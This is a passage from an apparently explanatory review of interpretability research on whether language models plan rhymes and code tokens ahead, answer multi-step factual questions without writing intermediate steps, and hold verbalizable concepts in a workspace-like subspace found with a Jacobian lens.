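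The study is therefore strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a line of verse, but only weak evidence about how often it does so. Outside researchers can't repeat the study because the model is closed. Later experiments used open models.

### Steering one token in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested rhymes with the same one-token steering that they used for articles. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "king". They computed steering vectors from 85 lines per family, then sampled 50 steered completions for each of the other 20.

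Steering that one token was enough to change the rhyme. Most models rhymed with the new family about as often as they had rhymed with the original one without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly anyway. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

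To measure whether those earlier words lead to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of each second line and gave the rest back to the model without the first line. The model might have to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without being shown that the first line ended in "brick". If it still supplies "trick" or another word from that rhyme family unusually often, the wording itself must favour the rhyme. Maar and colleagues set the chance level at the average frequency of the rhyme families the line was not written for. All 23 models exceeded it, and lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured theirs. They conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism.

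### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and report that only Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information at the line break.

Their probes found such information in many models. They trained one probe on hidden states at the line break and another on those at the first word of the second line, then compared how well each predicted the coming rhyme word. The line-break probe was more accurate by 0.11 in Gemma-3-1B and by 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B. It also had a clear advantage in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but not in models from those families with up to 8 billion parameters.

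To find out whether models use this information, Ma and Rui ran pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the hidden state at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer this way redirected up to 63% of outputs. The effect was close to zero in every other model they tested, even Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large.

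They also replaced the hidden states at all layers at once, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table gives the share of outputs that used the substituted rhyme.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to work. The model apparently copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break and reads it from there afterwards. Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ran the "fright" prompt with only its last word replaced, recorded what these heads contributed to the line break, and inserted those contributions into an otherwise unchanged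 run. This redirected 57% of outputs, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

The 63% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. The 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A check using steering vectors on far more prompts produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases, so the effect is not in doubt.

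Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses the rhyme information at the line break, or only does so when someone inserts a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues partly answered this by blocking the same model's attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked. It could still rhyme with either one available, but its wording favoured the rhyme most strongly when it could attend to both. The line break therefore seems to be useful but not essential in ordinary use.

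### "Universal" and "only one model"

The two studies largely agree. Maar and colleagues used whichever position worked best in each model. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui also found that patching the last word was effective in every family, in models with about 3 billion parameters or more. Of the 14 models they tested, only Gemma3 27B showed an effect at the line break. This doesn't contradict the result for Gemma2 9B, because they didn't test any Gemma2 models.

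Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words that rhyme with "night" and is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme. It is not active at the line break after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break, and steering that model at the line break doesn't work.

The two teams disagree about how to describe a model that responds to edits at the last word. Maar and colleagues say that such a model has a plan and stores it at that word, while Ma and Rui say that it conditions on the rhyme word throughout. Their own definition doesn't settle the matter, because it counts any position as a planning site if replacing its hidden state redirects the rhyme, which would include the last word.

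### Does steering the last word reveal a plan?

The effect at the last word has a simpler explanation. The hidden state there represents the word itself, including how it sounds, so an edit that makes "wing" look like a word ending in "-ight" in effect changes the last word of the first line in the prompt. A model that improvised its entire second line would still rhyme with the new word.

Maar and colleagues argue that if a position held no representation of the plan, editing that position couldn't change a later word in a predictable way. This argument holds for the line break, which has no sound of its own, but not for the last word before it, because the rhyme depends on that word whether or not the model plans.

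The depth at which the edits succeed supports the simpler explanation. Ma and Rui list a successful patch at layer 0, the bottom of the network, where replacing "dark" with "night" led a Gemma-3 model to continue with "and then she saw a strange and eerie light". At that depth the model has done little more than identify the word, so it can hardly have chosen an ending. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, too, steering the last word typically worked in the lower layers. They checked that steering doesn't merely swap a final word fragment shared by all the words in a rhyme family, and most of their rhyme words were single tokens, but steering could still be changing the perceived sound of the word.

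Success at the line break is better evidence, since the model must have moved the information there, but representing a rhyme sound doesn't mean the model has chosen a word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models at the line break towards one word within a rhyme family, "night" or "light". This changed the word's probability by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B, and they found single-word steering generally weak. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. The Claude 3.5 Haiku result goes further than any of these because "rabbit" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model can't have copied it.

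### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen propose a strict definition of planning, under which an early representation of the rhyme counts as a plan only if it also shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. They tested this on the Qwen-3 models from their article experiments. They had Qwen-3 32B write first lines on 43 topics, kept 985 of those lines, and had each model add a second line. Given "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the smallest wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing". The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if near-rhymes that share the same vowel are included.

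Hanna and Ameisen then looked for the features that represent the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. They multiplied the activations of these features by −3 and added the rhyme features of an unrelated couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a fairly good rate given how often they rhyme without intervention. The words in the middle of the line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

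But the new words did not clearly lead to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then asked the model to finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme equally often from either line. When they gave the model the steered line but stopped steering, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. They conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning.

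This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found in their regeneration test that the wording favours the rhyme in every model, including several from the same Qwen-3 family. The results differ partly because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and, in the main comparison, kept steering the model. This gave the model a strong signal about which sound to produce, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording could point to the rhyme. They also tested only whether the rate exceeded chance, which it can do even if the tendency is weak.

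The regeneration test may also pick up shared subject matter rather than planning. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about the night, and so is the line that follows it. A model given only this second line could supply "light" or "bright" because of the subject, even if the earlier words were not chosen to suit the rhyme. Steering vectors might also transfer subject matter, since researchers compute them from whole lines of verse. Maar and colleagues rebalanced some families in which too many training lines ended on the same word, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Their result is good evidence that second lines tend to suit their rhymes, but weaker evidence that planning causes this.

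### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen's feature circuits show how a model can rhyme without planning the whole line. The larger Qwen-3 models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the last few words of a line of verse activate. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line and bring its rhyme sound forward. Features for that sound stay active until the model writes a word that fits, and then other features end the line.

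Hanna and Ameisen tested each part of this account. Amplifying the features that detect an approaching line end made most models rhyme more than two words early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Reversing the same features cut the share of couplets that rhymed to below 20% in all but the smallest model. However, this test used only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully. The text remained fluent, so the intervention had not simply broken the model.

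Maar and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Gemma2 9B. Throughout the second line, two attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they affect the choice of the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line. In four couplets, setting only these two heads to their values under steering recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect at a point where the original and steered lines diverge.

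#### Is a model that looks back planning?

Where a model stores the rhyme seems to matter less here than the debate over the line break suggests. A poet who looks back at the first line before writing each word may still be working towards a rhyme. Similarly, a model could reread the rhyme word at every step and use it to choose a word that leads to a suitable ending. That would satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's definition, at least if a rhyme sound counts as the planned concept. Conversely, a model that copied the rhyme to the line break but didn't use it until the last word would still be improvising, even though it had stored the information early.

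The more useful test is how early the rhyme begins to affect word choice, and whether the affected words make the ending more natural. By that standard, the Qwen-3 models plan a few words ahead at most. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote it. These often appeared where the word needed a short lead-in, as in "in the night". To test such features, they amplified them in the middle of children's stories. Amplifying a feature for "dream" could produce "had a recurring dream", and larger models adapted their wording to the target word more often. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent up to it, and had wording adapted to it.

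This would also explain the positive regeneration results. If a model looks back two or three words before the end and then writes "bathed in a golden", the shortened line will favour "light" even though the model had no plan when it began the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model in these experiments with evidence that it chooses a specific word at the line break and that this word can reshape most of a line. Size may explain the difference, but it can't be the only factor among the open models, since Gemma2 9B responds at the line break and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

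### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani and colleagues applied their own criteria to Gemma-2-2B's ending for the carrot couplet, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and found no planning at any point in the line. The circuit behind "habit" contained one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, which was active on phrases such as "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the model combining sound and meaning only at the end of the line.

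The result concerns one small model and one couplet, so it doesn't show that small models never plan a rhyme. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python problems that its instruction-tuned version solves. Their method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, with no clear pattern separating the two groups, and left the other 36 unclassified.

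In one planning case, the model had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by the second element of each pair. This requires an extra instruction, which comes after a comma and ends with the position number "1". A feature for that "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma, which comes eight tokens before the "1". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the code lacked the instruction and failed the test. The comma depended on the "1" that came later, much as "an" depends on "accountant".

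Nainani and colleagues also ran the base version of Gemma-2-2B on the 24 problems. It solved all 11 that the instruction-tuned version had solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that version had solved by planning. The sample is small, and the instruction-tuned version's perfect score results from how they selected the problems. In some of its failures, the base model had planned for the wrong token. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, it represented both the "2" that the correct formula needs and a minus sign that belongs to an incorrect one, and it wrote the incorrect formula. When they suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. They infer that instruction tuning improves the selection of plans and doesn't create the ability to plan.

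## Answering two-step questions without writing the middle step

To answer a two-step question directly, a model needs to represent something it may never write, whereas a model that plans a rhyme later writes the word it represented. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and immediately replies "Austin", the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers have looked for a representation of Texas in models' hidden states, and have also measured how often models answer such questions correctly when they can't write anything first.

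### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced the circuit behind its answer, "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. These combine with the Texas features to activate features that favour "Austin".

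The researchers tested each part by suppressing it in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital instead, the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

The researchers then replaced the middle step. They identified the model's features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model that relied only on a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not have changed its answer this way. The swaps that needed a stronger intervention were those that replaced Texas with something other than a US state.

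The circuit also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model therefore used the middle step and a memorised association at the same time, and both favoured Austin.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a similar two-stage process in Gemma-2-27B, though the prompt gave even fewer clues to the middle step. The prompt listed pairs such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra", and the model had to complete the pair for a new city. Neither the countries nor the word "capital" appeared, so the model had to infer from the examples that it should go from city to country to capital. Its accuracy was high with twenty examples.

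The researchers prepared a second list that paired universities with telephone calling codes and ended on a different country. They copied the output of one pair of attention heads, in layer 24, from the end of this list to the end of the list of capitals. The other country's capital, which normally ranked in the hundreds or thousands, became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and one of its top ten at least 73% of the time. If the heads had carried a finished answer, the model should have moved towards a calling code, so they must have carried the country itself, which other heads deeper in the model turned into a capital. Gemma-2-2B, which was much less accurate, had a weaker and noisier version of the same circuit.

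### Right answers without a middle step

These experiments show that some models can go through the middle step, but not how often a correct answer depends on it, because a model can also answer correctly without it in two ways. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues illustrate both with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" may have appeared together so often in the model's training data that it connects them without working out the year. Or the model may answer with a country that has often hosted the Olympics, without using her name.

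A model could use either shortcut to answer the Dallas question. Texts that mention Dallas often mention Austin too. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, Claude 3.5 Haiku still named state capitals, so half of the question was enough to narrow the answer considerably.

To exclude memorised associations, Yang and colleagues left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also removed questions that a model could get right by guessing. On the remaining questions, the best models could still combine facts they knew in 80% of cases when the middle step was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

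No outside researcher can search the undisclosed training data of commercial models, so this kind of filter is approximate. Other teams have tried to prevent shortcuts by the way they construct the questions:

- Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, built chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and discarded any chain in which the database directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. They also discarded chains in which the name of one entity contained the name of a later one.
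- Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined facts that have nothing to do with each other. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.
- Mikita Balesni and colleagues, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), trained models on invented facts that could not have been in their original training data.

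Tests with invented facts are the most tightly controlled, but a model may not store a fact learned only in a short round of extra training the way it stores the capital of Texas. Its failure to combine invented facts could therefore understate how well it combines familiar ones.

### Why knowing both facts wasn't enough

By 2024 it was clear that models often failed to combine two facts even when they could recall both. In an earlier study, Yang's team had looked for each step separately. They found substantial evidence that models carried out the first, such as getting from Dallas to Texas, but only moderate evidence for the second. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

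One explanation is that results the model hasn't written out can't move back down to lower layers. Suppose a model looks up the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas mainly in its lower layers. This works when the prompt contains the word "Texas". In the Dallas question, the model identifies Texas only after some layers of processing, and by then it may have passed the layers that could have supplied "Austin".

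*Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) proposed this explanation. Its main test, as described in *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), was to copy hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones. This improved the models' answers to multi-step questions. The copying adds no new facts and only lets the model run a result through the earlier layers again, so the improvement is good evidence that the models had the knowledge they needed but reached the middle step too late to use it.

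Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. Without written reasoning, the models did no better than chance. They could still succeed without it when only one of the facts was invented and they already knew the other.

The order of the layers can explain why models fail to combine two invented facts. Training on one fact at a time rewards a model for answering when the subject is in the text, which it can do with lower layers alone. That training doesn't require it to store the second fact where a later step could reach it. However, Balesni and colleagues also tried to train the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, and the models still couldn't combine them, so having the facts in the right order is apparently not enough.

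#### What the upper layers learn

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a reason. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts of the form $(e_1, r, e_2)$, where $r$ is a relation that leads from one entity to another. A two-step question chains two of these facts:

$$(e_1, r_1, r_2) \rightarrow e_3, \quad \text{where } (e_1, r_1) \rightarrow e_2 \text{ and } (e_2, r_2) \rightarrow e_3$$

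The training data included every fact on its own. For one group of facts (the practised group), it also included examples of two-step questions.

After long training, the model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in two-step questions during training, even if the first had not. If the model had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance, however long it trained.

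The first step did not cause the failures, since the model had formed a representation of the middle entity $e_2$ by layer 5. Late in training, the model usually still answered correctly when Zhang and colleagues replaced this representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact. It had therefore learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact it appeared in.

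The difference was in the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, it finds the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by fitting a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer, which fit almost perfectly for single facts and much worse for two-step questions. Since the unpractised facts had reached the upper layers only as answers already found, those layers had never learned to look up a fact about an entity.

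If this is right, teaching the upper layers to look up the unpractised facts should help, even without any two-step examples. Zhang and colleagues trained only those layers on single facts, presented as pairs of hidden states instead of text, and accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had failed. Making the upper and lower halves of the network share parameters, so that the model runs through one set of layers twice, also worked.

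This may also explain Balesni and colleagues' mixed result. Their example of success starts from an invented fact about someone called Kevin, so the fact the model already knew would have come second. Familiar facts appear in many contexts during pretraining, so a model is more likely to have learned to use them as a second step. The explanation is less certain for models the size of GPT-4o, because Zhang and colleagues' main evidence comes from a small model and symbolic data.

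### When the answer appears before the middle step

The account so far depends on models working through a question in order, with the middle entity appearing in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with two to four steps from the MQuAKE dataset. They copied hidden states into a different prompt, much as Pal and colleagues did with "New York City", and recorded the first layer from which the model could name each entity in the chain.

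For two-step questions, the middle entity could be read in earlier layers than the answer, as expected. In Llama 3 8B, the middle entity could be read at the subject of the question from layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token from layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the order reversed. The final answer could be read at the last token from layer 4.2, before the first middle entity at layer 5.6.

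A strict step-by-step process can't produce the answer before the middle steps it depends on. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the early layers recall many facts loosely related to the words of the question, including some that belong to later steps, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them, so an answer that appears early is a guess based on association. When they corrupted hidden states in the early layers, the probability of the correct answer fell, and it fell more in the weaker model and on questions with more steps.

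This evidence counts against the layer-by-layer account as a general description of how models answer long questions. But a shortcut could also make a tentative answer appear early. By Liu and colleagues' counts, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41% of the four-step MQuAKE questions for which it could supply every individual fact. Much larger models correctly answered at most 12% of the four-step questions that Detkov and colleagues selected to prevent shortcuts. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that many of the correct MQuAKE answers didn't depend on working through the chain. If so, the reversal shows how models answer when a shortcut is available, and the layer-by-layer account may still apply to other questions.

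### How much depends on practice during pretraining

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary sentences instead of symbols. The researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They pretrained small GPT-2 models on the biographies and asked questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The models answered about 97% of single-step questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-step questions. Increasing the model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

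For some of the people, Karmim and colleagues then added pretraining texts that combined two facts. They fine-tuned the model on questions about most of these people and tested it on the rest.

| Combined texts in pretraining | Two-step accuracy, people in those texts | Two-step accuracy, people in no such text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the middle person | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the middle person out | 54% | 1% |
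| Structured records that leave the middle person out | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, with and without the middle person | 76% | 1% |

Training texts that spelled out the middle step did not help on their own, even though they contained the most information. A model that reads "Zinedine's friend is Thierry, and Thierry was born in May" can predict the month from "Thierry", so it gets no practice at finding Thierry itself. If the text leaves out Thierry's name, the model has to get from Zinedine to the birth month without it.

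The 76% probably overstates how well the model combines facts. The added texts were about the same people as the test questions, so the model may have memorised some of the combined facts directly. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the texts teach associations specific to each person rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1 or 2% throughout.

Karmim and colleagues also conclude that a model must have seen a person in combined contexts before it can answer two-step questions about them. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a narrower requirement. In Karmim and colleagues' data, people who appeared in no combined text had friends and enemies who didn't appear in any either, so the model had no practice at combining either fact in questions about them. Zhang and colleagues varied the two facts separately and found that practice was essential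 only for the second. In the Dallas question, this would mean that a model needs practice at using Texas as a middle step, but not at starting from Dallas.

This could also explain the gap between countries and years in Yang and colleagues' test. In ordinary text, writers often refer to a country indirectly, through its cities or citizens, and then say something about the country. They less often refer to a year through someone's birth and then say what else happened that year. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

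Models seem to need far more training data as the number of steps in a question rises. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four steps. The models could learn all of them, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. The layer-by-layer account predicts the need for more layers, since each step has to follow the one before. Starting with easier questions reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem.

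General-purpose pretraining provides this practice only slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on public text and then given the simple task of following a link to a person and retrieving that person's birth year. Guessing would score 33.3%. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

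### How many steps current models manage

Commercial models are far larger than these and train on much more text. Greenblatt's tests for Redwood Research required them to answer without writing anything first. Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, at least for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

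Detkov and colleagues tested open models, with reasoning switched off, on chains of one to six facts. They tested each model only on chains in which it could recall every fact. In a second version, they put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with sixteen decoy chains, so that the model had to combine the facts but not recall them.

| Test | Model | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
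|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, from memory | GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | At or near chance |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | At or near chance |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | At or near chance |
| Detkov and colleagues, from memory | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | 37–64% | Not reported in figures | At most 12% |
| Detkov and colleagues, facts in the prompt | Kimi | 100% | 99% | 81% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with meaningless filler tokens added after the question. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions, while Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The Gemini result is also less certain because Google offers no way to switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any answer returned with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had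 significantly inflated the score.

Even so, models have improved a lot since GPT-4. In many of Greenblatt's questions, the middle step is a number or a year, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of some element. The best models that Yang and colleagues tested almost always failed when the middle step was a year, which is no longer true of the strongest models. Newer models don't always do better, though, since Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Opus 4.5. Scores also depend on which facts are used. Claude Opus 4's two-step score rose from 31% to 52% on a set of better-known facts.

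#### Several facts at once or one after another

Models are better at recalling several facts at the same time than at using one fact to find the next. Greenblatt asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. The model can look up both numbers in parallel and then add them. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. He then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds a lookup that can't begin until the sum is ready. Accuracy fell to 7.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

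These models can easily name an element from its atomic number when the question gives the number. The extra lookup is hard because it comes late, which fits the idea that models run out of suitable layers better than the idea that they struggle to handle several facts at once.

Detkov and colleagues' results with facts in the prompt support the same conclusion. A model can retrieve these facts through attention, so it doesn't depend on having stored them in a particular layer. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron all scored 100% at two steps this way, but accuracy fell as the chains grew. At six steps, Kimi scored 29% and the other two were at chance. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could also draw on memory, they scored between 36% and 71% at six steps.

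Having the facts in the prompt does not help with every kind of two-step question. Detkov and colleagues also listed the connections of a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked the same three models for a point exactly two connections away from a given start. The models could name a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time, but a point two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. Each step in the Wikidata chains leads to a single next fact, whereas a step in the network leads to several points, and the model has to rule out any that are also direct neighbours.

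#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to manage more steps than earlier models. In an informal comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the tester wrote 24 prompts and told both models to answer without reasoning. OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens for either model. In one question, the models had to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and answer with the element that has that atomic number. Other versions replaced "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions.

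| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The tester estimated Astra's limit at about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. This rough estimate comes from a few hand-written questions with 20 to 50 attempts each, and is weaker evidence than Greenblatt's larger test. But the gap between the two models is large enough that the improvement is probably real.

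Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it can run its hidden states through some layers more than once. A fact that emerges too late on the first run could then be used on the second, as in Zhang and colleagues' model with shared layers. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited how far Astra uses this design. We can't tell from the comparison with Sol how much recurrent depth contributed, because other things also changed between the two models.

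## Holding and using intermediate results without writing them

When Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, it uses the intermediate result "Texas" in one later step. We can't tell from this whether the model stores "Texas" in a form that only the lookup of state capitals can use, or in a common form that would work equally well for finding the state's governor or counting the letters in its name. A person who has worked out that a riddle is about a spider can reuse that result to count its legs or spell its name. A common form might also help a model combine steps it had never practised together, which models in the two-step experiments often failed to do.

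Global workspace theory is an influential account of how the brain makes one piece of information available for many uses. In the theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, specialised processors for vision, language, movement and other functions work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control once it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. The workspace holds very little at a time, so contents compete to enter it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long-range connections broadcast the information.

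### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something comparable in models made by Anthropic, where they work. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because people can put the contents of the workspace into words, the researchers looked for the direction in hidden states that makes the model more likely to produce a given token, immediately or later in the text. They did this for each token in the model's vocabulary.

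Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a hidden state carries through the rest of the network. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in the final state changes when each number in the earlier state changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

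$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and then score the vocabulary as the model does after its last layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ contains the vocabulary's token vectors, "norm" rescales the result, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

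A hidden state may affect a later word for reasons specific to one text. Averaging over many texts keeps the effects that recur, so the lens finds concepts that the model could name, even when it is about to write something else. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats every hidden state as if it were already in the final layer's format. It finds much of the same content in later layers but mostly produces noise in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer and miss the steps before it.

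The Jacobian lens shows little that makes sense in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network, it shows concepts that often persist over several tokens and may not appear in the prompt or the output. In the last few layers, it shows the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues call the hidden states that can be built from a small number of lens directions the J-space, and describe them as verbalizable representations. The number must be small because the directions for the whole vocabulary could together make up any hidden state. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 directions are active above chance. The J-space part of hidden states accounts for at most about 10% of their variance. A base model also has a J-space, so next-token prediction is enough to produce it.

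### Replacing the middle step

To test whether the model uses a concept that the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues swap it for another. They measure how strongly a hidden state points along the directions for the original concept, $v_s$, and its replacement, $v_t$, then exchange the two amounts:

$$V=[v_s\;\;v_t],\qquad c=V^{+}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Everything else in the hidden state stays the same.

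One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and in its middle layers the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swap "spider" for "ant", the answer changes to "6". The lens is built so that strengthening the "ant" direction makes the model more likely to write "ant", but that construction should not make it more likely to write "6". The change therefore suggests that a later computation takes an animal and finds its number of legs.

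Another explanation is that the "ant" direction contains some of the direction for "6". In that case, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6" directly. But the swap of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network.

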